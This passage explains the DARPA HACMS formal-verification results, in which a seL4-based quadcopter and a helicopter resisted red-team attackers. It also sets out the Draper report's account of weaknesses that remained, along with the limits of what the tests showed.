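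The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software. They proved that it was free of memory errors and that it ignored any message that was malformed or came from an unauthorised sender. Given another six weeks, the attackers could not break in.

In the next, harder test, the researchers added an unverified camera program, which seL4 kept apart from the flight controls, and gave the attackers full control of the camera's side. The attackers destroyed the camera program while the quadcopter was flying, but they could not reach the flight controls or disturb the flight. Fisher and colleagues saw this isolation as a way to protect existing systems without verifying every part of them.

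DARPA says that in the final test the attackers failed to hack a helicopter in flight with two pilots on board, and that nobody has hacked it since. The attackers' own final report covers all the vehicles and is less triumphant. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017) credits the researchers with an "unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack, but lists three kinds of weakness that remained:

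- Some specifications did not match what people wanted. One aircraft could leave the area it was supposed to stay in, and attackers could make a ground vehicle hit obstacles because its designers had modelled its braking badly.
- The vehicles' communications were still vulnerable, because the project had largely excluded communications security from its goals.
- People who were not experts in the tools sometimes believed that they guaranteed more than they did, and built insecure systems as a result.

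The project also assumed that the hardware worked correctly, so the tests provide little evidence about attacks on processors. The tests do not show how much of the improvement came from the proofs, because the researchers had also rewritten much of the software in safer languages, added checks on who was sending messages, and separated critical parts from the rest. Some of these changes would have stopped many attacks without any proof, and the project did not test a vehicle with the new design but no verification.
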